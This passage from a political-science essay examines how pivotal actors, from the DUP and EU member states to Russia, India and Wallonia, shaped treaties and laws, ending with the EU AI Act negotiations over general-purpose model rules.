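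For a few days, the DUP's votes were decisive. On 19 October the Commons voted 322 to 306 to withhold approval of the agreement until it had passed the implementing law. Three days later it rejected Johnson's fast timetable for that law by 322 to 308. The DUP voted with the majority both times, and Johnson would have won both votes if its ten members had switched sides. But the DUP could only delay the agreement, because the EU would not give the party back the veto and Johnson no longer had a majority even with its support.

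Johnson responded by seeking an election, which gave the Conservatives 365 seats in December. They no longer needed the DUP, and in January 2020 Parliament approved the agreement despite the DUP's opposition, including the checks in the Irish Sea. By then much of the £1 billion was already in Northern Ireland's budgets, but the assurance of December 2017 had depended on the government needing the DUP's votes.

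## Statistical studies of bargaining success in international negotiations

The DUP case shows how one small party won an assurance and then lost it, but not how often small actors get the text they want. To find out, researchers have collected data on hundreds of disputed points in negotiations between states, mostly in the European Union, and compared each state's position with the result.

### Distance from the outcome

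The political scientist Robert Thomson and colleagues built the best-known dataset for a project called *The European Union Decides*. They asked experts about 162 significant disputes over 66 proposals for EU laws from 1999 to 2001. For each dispute, the experts placed on a scale the policy each of the 15 member states preferred and the eventual outcome. They also rated how much each state cared about the issue, called salience, from 0 to 100.

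*How the European Union does not work* (Golub 2012) illustrates the method with a dispute about honey labels. On a scale of possible outcomes, 0 meant that honey needed no label of origin, and 100 meant that the label had to name the region the honey came from. The actual outcome was scored at 80. It required a country label for honey from outside the EU, set special rules for blends, and allowed labels to name the region under certain conditions.

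| Member states | Position | Salience | Distance from outcome | Distance × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 70 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Luxembourg | 55 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Ireland | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Denmark, Finland, Germany, Sweden | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Netherlands, United Kingdom | 0 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |

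Portugal did better than Germany if success is measured only by the distance between a state's preferred position and the outcome. Golub multiplies that distance by salience, which reverses the order because Germany considered the issue fairly trivial. Neither figure measures influence. Austria got exactly what it wanted on an issue it didn't much care about, which looks more like luck, in Brian Barry's sense, than power.

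The measure also leaves out the status quo. Suppose EU law had previously required no label. The new law would then have reduced Portugal's distance from EU law from 100 points to 20 and increased the United Kingdom's from 0 to 80. Golub omits the status quo deliberately, as most researchers in this field do, because models that give it a large role predict EU decisions less accurately. The omission is reasonable for comparing how satisfied states are with EU law in general, but it is a drawback for studying a pivotal actor, whose bargaining position depends on what happens if it refuses.

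A state may also ask for more than it wants because it expects to give way later, and a good result will then look like a defeat. Thomson's team tried to prevent this by asking several people about the same issue, and Thomson later concluded that hidden positions were not a fundamental problem in the data. Still, *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) describes shifts of position as a fundamental feature of EU bargaining, so a state's measured success can depend on when its position is recorded. A state that asks only for what it knows the others will accept will look very successful, and this opposite error is harder to detect.

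### Large states, small states and the centre

Researchers who compared simple distances mostly found that EU states did about equally well. Arregui and Thomson (2009), in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, found no clear winners and losers in data from before and after the 2004 enlargement. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues (2019), in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, reached the same conclusion about the euro reforms of 2010 to 2015, which many observers believed Germany had dominated.

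Golub thinks the earlier researchers used too weak a test. They calculated an average for each state and checked whether the margins of error overlapped, while he compared states issue by issue and took salience into account. He paired each of the four largest states with each of the eleven others. The smaller state did significantly better in 7 of the 44 pairs, or in 14 if missing positions are filled in with estimates. The larger state did not do significantly better in any pair.

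The widest gap, between Finland and France, averaged 893 points of distance times salience. States gave an average salience of 58 to issues on which they took a position, so the gap equals about 15 points of distance on an issue of average salience. The difference is noticeable, but it comes from three years of lawmaking, and Golub warns that France, Germany and Italy may have done better before or afterwards.

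States' bargaining success depends partly on their positions. In Golub's analysis, each additional point of extremity in a state's position added about 55 points to its weighted loss, or nearly a full point of distance on an ordinary issue. States near the centre therefore do better, but partly because a compromise in the middle is far from both extremes, regardless of who brought it about.

Control of the agenda helped too. A state that held the Council's rotating presidency when the members reached agreement ended up about 8 points closer to the outcome on an ordinary issue. Negotiating skill, as experts judged it, made no measurable difference. According to an LSE blog post (2013) about the political scientist James Cross's research, states that intervened more often in negotiations tended to end up further from the outcome. The post interprets interventions as a sign that a state is already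 unhappy with how the talks are going.

None of this fully explains why France and Germany did so badly. Golub considers whether small states were being compensated for losses elsewhere, but rejects the idea because they also receive a disproportionate share of EU money.

The voting rule matters more for the question of pivotal actors. France's unexplained handicap was 735 weighted points where a qualified majority could pass a law. Where the law needed unanimity, the handicap was 52 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Golub suggests that states of any size can use a formal veto effectively. But the veto didn't protect states with extreme positions. They lost 73 weighted points for each point of extremity under unanimity, and 43 under majority voting. A likely reason is that a veto helps only states that want less change than the others, because a state that wants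 much more change gains nothing by refusing a modest text.

Researchers could use newer data to test how far these results hold. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud, 2022) extended the collection to 363 issues between 1999 and 2019. The latest version, *DEU IV*, covers 113 issues from 2019 to 2024, the term in which the EU adopted its AI Act, but it focuses on party groups in the European Parliament rather than member states.

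### Vetoes against size

EU states can revise their founding treaties only if every one of them accepts the final text. The political scientist Jonathan Slapin used this requirement to test whether a veto gives a state more influence than its size does, first in *Bargaining Power at Europe's Intergovernmental Conferences* (2008) and then in a book, *Veto Power* (2011). He examined 228 issues at the conference that produced the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. For each issue, he looked at which governments wanted to keep the existing rule and whether the treaty changed it.

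In every version of Slapin's analysis, the number of states that wanted to keep a rule predicted whether it survived. Weighting each state by the size of its economy added little or nothing, as we would expect if vetoes matter more than size.

One proposal, for example, would have made votes in the Council depend partly on population. In Slapin's model, it has a 28.8 per cent chance of adoption if eight states oppose it. A ninth opponent lowers that chance by 4.6 percentage points if it is Germany and by 5.4 if it is Denmark.

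Although each government could veto the treaty, a single opponent was seldom enough to keep an item out of it. If we count states without a recorded position as opponents, items had less than an even chance of inclusion once five states opposed them, and very little chance once nine did. Changes to the EU's own institutions were harder to get in, and six opponents almost always stopped them. This makes sense if a government can reject the treaty only as a whole. It has to decide which few clauses are worth threatening a veto over, and it needs allies to block any others it opposes.

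Slapin also estimated how much each state's support raised an item's chance of inclusion, holding the other states' positions fixed. This corrects for luck better than measuring distance does, and is close to the test for influence over design. Sweden's support had the largest estimated effect. When seven states supported an item, its chance of inclusion was about 20 percentage points higher if Sweden was one of them. The difference was more than 10 points for Denmark and France, and close to zero for Germany and the United Kingdom.

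These estimates are rough because they must separate the influence of 15 governments, the Commission and the European Parliament in a single negotiation. They also cover only whether the treaty changed a rule, not what the new rule said. The small sceptical states in Slapin's study mainly succeeded in preserving the status quo, which is closer to Coleman's power to prevent than to influence over drafting.

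### What a reluctant parliament adds

*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) uses the same conference to test the Schelling conjecture that a government can benefit from a parliament that is hard to please. The talks began with an ambitious draft covering 79 issues, and the governments removed 39 of them. Hug and König counted the issues on which each government's position differed from the old rules, the draft and the final treaty, weighting all issues equally.

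| Government | Distance from old rules | Distance from draft | Distance from treaty | Gain from the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26.00 | 53.00 | 24.75 | 28.25 |
| Denmark | 28.75 | 50.25 | 18.75 | 31.50 |
| Sweden | 32.50 | 46.50 | 19.75 | 26.75 |
| Germany | 34.25 | 44.75 | 30.00 | 14.75 |
| Belgium | 58.00 | 21.00 | 29.25 | −8.25 |

Seven governments, including the first four in the table, were closer to the old rules than to the draft, so they would have preferred no treaty to the draft. After the cuts, all 15 preferred the treaty to the old rules. The treaty was 28 points closer to what the United Kingdom wanted than the draft had been, but only 1.25 points closer than the old rules. This small gain over the old rules is close to what the Romer-Rosenthal model predicts for a pivot that receives a final offer. Belgium lost from the cuts but still gained 28.75 points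 compared with the old rules.

Denmark and Germany wanted fairly similar things, but their parliaments differed, and Denmark gained twice as much from the cuts. Danish ratification needed either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum. The Danish party with the deciding votes in parliament was sceptical of integration in most policy areas, while the decisive German parties were sceptical in hardly any.

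To see whether this pattern was general, Hug and König estimated whether each government and the decisive party in its parliament preferred the old rules in each of six policy areas. They inferred each party's views from surveys of its supporters. For each area in which only the parliament preferred the old rules, the government got about 5.7 points closer to what it wanted, almost the same as the 5.9 points when only the government preferred them. When both did, the gain was 11.6 points.

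The evidence supports Schelling, but not strongly. There are only 15 governments, and they surely didn't care equally about animal welfare and a common defence policy. A government that likes the old rules also gains whenever an item disappears, even if another state had it removed. Slapin's results suggest that this effect matters. Governments with more sceptical parliaments got their way more often, with a correlation of 0.65. But when he instead used his estimates of influence, which hold the other states' positions constant, the correlation fell to 0.29, which could easily have arisen by chance.

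Governments seem to believe that promising a referendum helps them bargain. According to König, Daimer and Finke (2008), ten governments announced referendums on the proposed EU constitution while still negotiating it. Some may have wanted concessions, and others were under pressure from their domestic opposition after a neighbouring country announced a referendum. Such a promise probably wins fewer concessions when many governments make it at once.

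### When the others can start again without you

The Amsterdam conference ended in a treaty, and the lawmaking studies can measure distance only from an outcome. The data are therefore likely to miss the influence of a small state whose refusal makes a negotiation collapse, and the influence of a state when nobody proposes a clause because everyone expects it to refuse.

EU states also gained money and exemptions through their vetoes. Every existing member can block the admission of a new one. Christina Schneider argues in *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009) that members who expected to lose from enlargement consented in return for a redistribution of its gains. This included temporary limits on the newcomers' rights, such as their citizens' right to work in other member states. Satisfying a pivotal member could thus disadvantage candidates, which had no vote.

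Slapin argues that the veto is strong in the EU because the other members can't credibly threaten to expel a state or carry on without it. He finds that as Britain's economy became more closely tied to the continent, its threats to leave became less effective and its threats to block decisions became more so.

World trade talks lack that protection. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, take decisions by consensus, so any member present can formally block one. Yet Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) finds that the United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, dominated the agenda. In his account, the early stage of a trade round follows the rules fairly closely, and weaker states can make their own proposals. The two also learn at this stage what others want and would accept, which helps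 them draft a package.

The United States and the European Community then close the round by using their market power. At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the package included rules on intellectual property that many developing countries had resisted. The United States and the Community required any country joining the new organisation to accept the whole package, and they withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused would have lost the access to both markets that the old agreement had guaranteed. It could still say no, but refusing no longer preserved the status quo, as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

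## Case histories of treaties that depended on one party

Negotiators of other treaties have found it harder to proceed without a reluctant party than the two largest markets did in the Uruguay Round. In five well-known cases, a treaty came to depend on one party or a small group. These parties included Russia and a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, and what they got in return varied from nothing to a new text.

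### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which limits the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. It would enter into force once 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, put the United States' share of those emissions at 36.1 per cent and Russia's at 17.4 per cent.

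At first no country could block the protocol alone, since the others had 63.9 per cent even without the United States. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration pulled out, arguing that complying would be too expensive and that the protocol was unfairly lenient towards developing countries (Physics Today, *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol*, 2004). The protocol then needed Russia, because the countries other than Russia and the United States had only 46.5 per cent. Without Australia's 2.1 per cent, it also needed Japan's 8.5 per cent, which it got when Japan ratified in 2002.

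The articles of the protocol were settled by this time, but governments were still negotiating the rules for applying them. One rule let a country count carbon absorbed by its managed forests towards its target, up to a national ceiling. At Bonn in July 2001, governments set Russia's ceiling at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and governments raised the ceiling to 33 million at Marrakesh that November. The increase is equivalent to about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over 2 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions.

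Russia didn't need the larger allowance to meet its target, which only required it to keep emissions at or below their 1990 level. By 1999, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, economic collapse had brought emissions 38 per cent below that level. The extra credits were useful mainly for selling to other countries, and the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer.

The trade deal that followed was probably worth more. In October 2003 the EU set six conditions for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, all concerning its energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. Meanwhile Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol and even compared it to Auschwitz. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this hostility was very likely part of a strategy to win trade concessions. A commentary published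 by the Carnegie Endowment in April 2004 argued that Putin had every reason to make the exchange, because the United States had hardly anything to offer him and he needed to give the EU something.

On 21 May 2004, the EU and Russia signed a protocol on Russia's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, as AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported, and settled for gradual increases in industrial gas prices. Putin said the same day that the EU's concessions would "inevitably have an impact on our positive attitude to the Kyoto process". The lower house of the Russian parliament approved ratification of the Kyoto Protocol in October by 334 votes to 73, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005.

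Russia got a change to a detail of the Kyoto Protocol's forest rules and a trade concession from the EU. It is unclear how much of the trade deal Russia owed to its pivotal position, because the EU wanted Russia in the WTO for its own reasons and might have given way on energy prices anyway. Russia also stood to gain from the protocol by selling its surplus allowances and attracting foreign investment in its inefficient industries, so it may have exaggerated its reluctance to ratify. The deal was also slow to deliver, as Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012.

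None of this altered the protocol's 1997 design, including the national targets, the 2008 to 2012 commitment period and emissions trading. The United States had much more influence on that design. At Kyoto its negotiators pressed for emissions trading, for targets averaged over several years and for limits on six gases instead of three, partly against European resistance. The other governments conceded much of this because they wanted the largest emitter to take part. But five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for industrial countries without also setting them for developing ones, and no president ever submitted the protocol for its consent.

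The United States thus greatly influenced the design of a treaty it never joined, while Russia decided whether the treaty came into force but changed little of its content. The American withdrawal strengthened Russia's position, as in the earlier threshold example.

### India and the nuclear test ban

India could block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at two points. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996, decides by consensus, so India could stop it from adopting a text. The other negotiators then gave India a second veto by making its ratification a condition of entry into force. India objected bitterly to this condition.

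Johnson (2009) follows the test-ban treaty negotiation almost day by day in *Unfinished Business*. In January 1996 India proposed that the treaty enter into force only after every party had committed to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a ban on tests alone would preserve the lead of the five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Those five would not accept a deadline, and many negotiators doubted that India meant the proposal seriously.

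China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty must also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain reasoned that a strict entry-into-force rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, which would isolate India and push it into joining. At the end of May, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, added to his draft a list of 37 states that hosted certain monitoring facilities, all of which would have to ratify before the treaty could take effect. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring system.

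On 20 June Ramaker proposed that if some of the listed states had not ratified after five years, the treaty would take effect anyway once 75 states had done so. If any of those 75 states objected, they could hold a conference and decide the matter by a two-thirds majority. India, Israel, Japan and the United States expressed interest, but China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan immediately rejected the idea. Ramaker's text of 28 June instead required ratification by all 44 participating members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, and listed them by name.

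In August India reduced its demand, proposing that any 65 ratifications should bring the treaty into force, apparently without the disarmament timetable. By then other non-aligned states that wanted changes had heard that the negotiations were closed. Yet the text was reopened for China, which wanted to make on-site inspections harder to approve. Each inspection would now need at least 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The United States accepted this because it feared that China would otherwise not sign.

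The list of 44 made India's ratification as necessary as China's, but China was close to signing and wanted a change of detail that the other nuclear powers could accept. By then most of them had little hope that India would sign, so they would have gained nothing from a concession to India. India's revised proposal would also have removed the pressure that China, Russia and Britain wanted to keep on India.

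India then blocked the text in Geneva. Belgium got the conference to issue it as an official document, and Australia took that document to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would never sign it.

India got none of what it had asked for. The preamble mentions disarmament, but other non-aligned states negotiated that wording, and it contains no timetable. India did keep its freedom to test nuclear weapons, which it used in May 1998. The British strategy also failed. Pakistan voted for the treaty in New York but refused to sign before India did, so the rule that was supposed to isolate India let either country keep the treaty out of force. In a later article on the lessons of the talks, Johnson concludes that states "cannot be coerced or guilt-tripped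 into joining a treaty".

Ramaker might have avoided this outcome. A former State Department official recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five recognised powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. If that recollection is right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that didn't depend on India, and its insistence on the strict rule was partly a bluff. Few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo.

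Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is") counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 required for entry into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India is no longer pivotal in the strict sense, because even if it ratified, eight other required ratifications would still be missing.

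The treaty has been of some use in the meantime. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are operating. The head of the treaty's organisation told the General Assembly that fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The recognised nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, so the treaty is not the only reason testing declined. But states can evidently follow much of a regime that one of them has kept from becoming law, although they can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

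### Wallonia and the EU-Canada trade agreement

The EU and Canada finished negotiating their Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) in 2014. EU governments treated it as a "mixed" agreement, which also covers matters within national powers, so every member state had to sign it. Belgium's federal government can't sign such an agreement without the consent of its regions. That gave a veto to Wallonia, which has less than 1 per cent of the EU's population.

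Wallonia's parliament had set out its objections in April 2016. It worried about farming, public services, and labour and environmental standards, and above all about the special tribunal in which foreign investors could sue governments. On 14 October, less than two weeks before the planned signing, it voted 46 to 16 against letting Belgium sign. Wallonia's head of government, Paul Magnette, wanted legally binding guarantees on the issues the parliament had raised. The EU and Canada missed their planned date, but the Belgian governments reached a compromise on 27 October, and the EU and Canada signed three days later.

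Wallonia's refusal won concessions in documents accompanying the EU-Canada trade agreement, but didn't change the agreement's text. One of these documents is the Joint Interpretative Instrument, in which the EU, its member states and Canada affirm, among other things, that governments keep the right to regulate in the public interest. Under the international law of treaties, a tribunal must consider such an instrument when interpreting the agreement. Officials had drafted most of the instrument before the Walloon vote, partly to satisfy critics in Germany and Austria, so Wallonia was responsible only for the late additions.

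The other gains are in 38 statements attached to the minutes of the EU's Council. In the Belgian statement, the federal government promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investor tribunal was compatible with EU law. Wallonia and several other Belgian authorities added that they did not intend to ratify the agreement with the tribunal in its existing form, unless their parliaments decided otherwise. The EU also left the tribunal out of the parts it would apply before national ratification. Germany's constitutional court had made a similar demand the day before the Walloon vote, so here too a much larger actor was pressing for a similar outcome to Wallonia's.

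In 2019 the Court of Justice found the tribunal compatible with EU law and cited the Joint Interpretative Instrument in its reasoning. Wallonia's declarations thus had some legal effect, though not the one its parliament had hoped for.

Wallonia became pivotal only after the text was closed. Any change would have needed the consent of Canada and the other 27 member states, whereas a declaration mostly repeated what they already believed the text to mean. But whether a text stays closed depends partly on whether the parties want to change it. In early 2016, well after the negotiations had formally ended, the EU and Canada replaced the old system of investor arbitration with the new tribunal because the European Commission, several large member states and the new Canadian government all wanted to. They presented the change as a legal revision.

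Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, so the EU and Canada can trade under it without waiting for Wallonia to ratify it. The EU has since reduced the chance of a similar refusal. After another opinion from the Court of Justice in 2017, it split its agreement with Singapore into a trade treaty that needs no national ratification and an investment treaty that does.

### Industrial states and the Law of the Sea

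The industrial states that stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea got its text rewritten after it had been finalized. The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Most of it deals with matters such as navigation, fishing and coastal waters, and the industrial states found those provisions largely acceptable. They objected to Part XI, which covers mining on the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

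Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on request, governments would help finance its first mine, and the Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After 15 years of commercial mining, a conference would review the system, and three quarters of the parties could eventually impose amendments on the rest. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany never signed it. France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying it.

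None of these states could stop the convention from entering into force, because ratification by any 60 states was enough. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993, and almost all of the ratifying states were developing countries. They faced running a seabed regime a year later without the states that had the capital and technology to mine and would have paid much of the Authority's budget. Several industrial states had also passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed among themselves not to license overlapping sites.

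The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks on the problem in 1990. In July 1994, less than four months before the convention was due to enter into force, the General Assembly adopted an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The title is misleading, because the agreement disapplies many of the provisions it claims to implement:

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
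|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on request | Obligation no longer applies |
| Production | Ceiling on output | Ceiling no longer applies |
| The Enterprise | Governments help finance its first mine | No such duty; the Enterprise starts through joint ventures |
| Later amendments | Three quarters of the parties can bind the rest after the review | Special procedure no longer applies |
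| Decisions of the Authority's Council | Majorities that vary with the subject | Groups of states, including large investors and consumers, can block |

The agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the convention, and no state can now join the convention without also accepting the agreement. It also guarantees a seat on the Council to the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, which was the United States.

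This was a redesign, although the Authority survived, as did the principle that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. The industrial states' absence explains much of it. They lost little by staying out, because they could already enjoy most of the convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters as customary law, while the seabed regime could not work without them. But seabed mining now looked much less profitable than it had in the 1970s, and many developing countries had turned towards market economics since 1982, so the old Part XI was worth less to its defenders. This makes it hard to tell how much of the redesign came from the industrial states' leverage and how much from their opponents' weaker attachment to the original terms.

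Germany joined the convention in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved either the agreement or the convention. As at Kyoto, the other parties changed the regime to suit the United States, which still did not join.

### China, India and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. It entered into force in January 1989 without China or India, whose ratification it did not need. Both countries used little CFC per person, but they mattered because their use might grow.

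The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person annually. China and India had a combined population of about 2 billion in 1990. Had their consumption grown to that limit, they would have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the 1.1 million tonnes the world used in 1986. Outside the protocol, they would not have had even that limit. Because all countries share the ozone layer, other countries could not have protected themselves from this growth by cutting their own use.

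Both governments asked for money to pay for the switch to substitutes, and for access to the technology. India in particular wanted its obligations to depend on receiving them. The parties were due to revise the protocol at a meeting in London in June 1990, so they could still change its terms. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition once the others agreed to state that the fund would not set a precedent.

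The London meeting created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' additional costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, to rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The negotiators had China and India in mind, with $40 million to be added when each joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

Some of what they obtained was a side payment, but part of it became a permanent feature of the regime. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need separate majorities of developing countries and donors. A new clause states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that considers the help inadequate can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.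 This is less than the automatic exemption India had wanted.

At the same meeting, the parties tightened the limit on CFCs from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and kept the ten-year delay for developing countries. They did not soften the controls on the chemicals themselves to get China and India to join.

Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join, besides money. From 1990 the protocol banned its members from importing CFCs from non-members, and it provided for later restrictions on goods that contained them. These rules mattered to any country that hoped to export refrigerators. Because the fund and the trade ban both encouraged countries to join, we can't tell from the accessions of China and India what either would have achieved alone.

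### What made the difference

The five outcomes can be compared against three conditions: whether the text was still open to negotiation, whether the other parties could proceed without the pivotal actor, and whether they would still need that actor's resource once the treaty existed.

| Actor and treaty | Was the text open? | Could the others proceed alone? | Was the resource needed after adoption? | What the actor got |
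|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Kyoto | Articles closed, rules open until late 2001 | Not under the threshold | Ratification, once | Detail and payment |
| India, test ban | Yes, until August 1996 | They could adopt the treaty but not bring it into force | Yes, ratification and lasting restraint | Nothing it asked for |
| Wallonia, CETA | No | They could not sign, but could later apply most of it | Little | Declarations beside the text |
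| Industrial states, Law of the Sea | Formally closed, then rewritten | They could bring it into force but not make mining work | Yes, capital and technology | Redesign of one part |
| China and India, Montreal | Yes, at the 1990 revision | Treaty already in force, but its success was at risk | Yes, for decades | Payment and new institutions |

Taking part while the text was still open did not guarantee influence. India took part in the test ban talks throughout and gained nothing, while the industrial states got the seabed rules rewritten 12 years after the conference had voted on them. Closing a text makes it harder to change, but not impossible. The parties to the Law of the Sea were willing to change theirs anyway, whereas the parties to CETA were not, and a declaration was enough to get Wallonia's consent.

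A formal threshold for entry into force can be a poor guide to whether the other parties could achieve what they wanted on their own. Developing countries could bring the Law of the Sea Convention into force by themselves, but this was of little use if nobody would mine under it. By contrast, supporters of the test ban could not bring the treaty into force without India, but they could open it for signature, build the monitoring system and discourage testing. For most of them this was better than reopening the talks, and for the nuclear powers it was much better than a deadline for giving up their weapons.

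The kind of concession an actor gets seems to depend most on whether the other parties have a continuing need for its resource. Russia and Wallonia each had to consent only once, and received a payment, a detail or a declaration in return. The seabed regime needed investment year after year, and the ozone regime needed China and India to keep reducing their use of CFCs. In both cases the actors got lasting roles in the regime's institutions, such as blocking groups in a council or seats on a fund's committee. One reason may be that such an actor can withhold its cooperation later if the others break their promises, so they have less to lose by giving it a share in the decisions.

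India's experience in 1996 doesn't fit this pattern, since a test ban needs its parties to keep refraining from testing. The size of India's demand probably explains why. Dropping the production ceiling or paying $240 million left the other parties with most of what they wanted, but a ten-year deadline for nuclear disarmament would have taken away what the five nuclear powers valued most. India later made a more modest proposal, but by then the text was nearly final and India already seemed unwilling to sign.

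With only five cases and at least four possible explanations, many other readings would fit just as well. The cases also aren't a random sample, since they are famous for a party's loud refusal and for how much their outcomes differ. A pivotal state that ratified without asking for anything would have attracted no attention, and the cases miss failed talks and unwritten clauses, as the EU data do. The five therefore can't show how often a pivotal actor gets a redesign. They are even weaker evidence about small actors, because only Wallonia was small, and it got the least of the parties that got anything. Estimating the frequency would require a list of every treaty that at some point depended on one party's consent, whether or not that party made a demand.

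## AI laws that depended on one party, senator or governor

Lawmakers publish successive drafts of a bill, so readers can often compare the text before and after a pivotal actor intervened. Three AI safety laws have depended on such an actor since 2023: the European Union's AI Act, California's law on the most advanced models and New York's RAISE Act. So has a US Senate proposal to suspend state AI laws.

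### The EU AI Act while the text was open

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the 27 member states vote. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of all such models. By October negotiators were discussing a tiered system with heavier duties for the most capable models.

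In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers could choose whether to sign a code, and it would bind those that did. But there would be no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

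The three governments could not block the law by themselves. A measure of this kind passes the Council with the votes of at least 15 states that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can form a blocking minority, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany has about 19 per cent of the population, France 15 and Italy 13. Their combined 47 per cent was more than enough, but they needed a fourth state of any size.

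Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that the Parliament was united against exempting the most powerful models. The deal of December 2023 put transparency duties on developers of all general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules. The deal kept codes as "codes of practice", which a developer can follow to show that it complies with the law.

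The three governments therefore failed to keep the rules from being binding, but won a concession on how developers could comply with them. Comparing the deal only with the Parliament's June text, which had no tiers, would overstate their influence, because the tiers were under discussion before the joint paper appeared. If the three governments had agreed with the Parliament, the lower tier might have been stricter and the codes less prominent, though nobody can say by how much.

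Lobbying is a rival explanation. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were developing their own models and lobbied their governments, according to sources quoted by Insurance Journal (2024). The governments may simply have been passing on what the two companies wanted. The text would then reflect the companies' wishes, but the companies still needed governments with votes in the Council.

### The same law after the text closed

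The December deal settled the main points, and officials wrote out the details over the following weeks. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was still withholding judgment. His party, the Free Democrats, was the smallest in Germany's three-party coalition and had won 92 of the 736 seats in the Bundestag. On 13 December he told the Bundestag's digital committee that he would judge the result once he saw it in writing, and that France and Italy took much the same view. An opposition member replied that he liked Wissing's position but had no impression that it had influenced the negotiations at all. The minutes, in Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), record Wissing's answer that his ministry had played an important part, notably by proposing a code of conduct for AI developers to the G7.

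Wissing's party had a strong formal position because of how Germany votes in Brussels. Coalition partners normally commit to a common line, and if their ministries can't agree on one, Germany abstains, which diplomats call "the German vote". Only votes in favour count towards the required majority, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A party with an eighth of the seats in the Bundestag could therefore withhold the support of the EU's most populous state.

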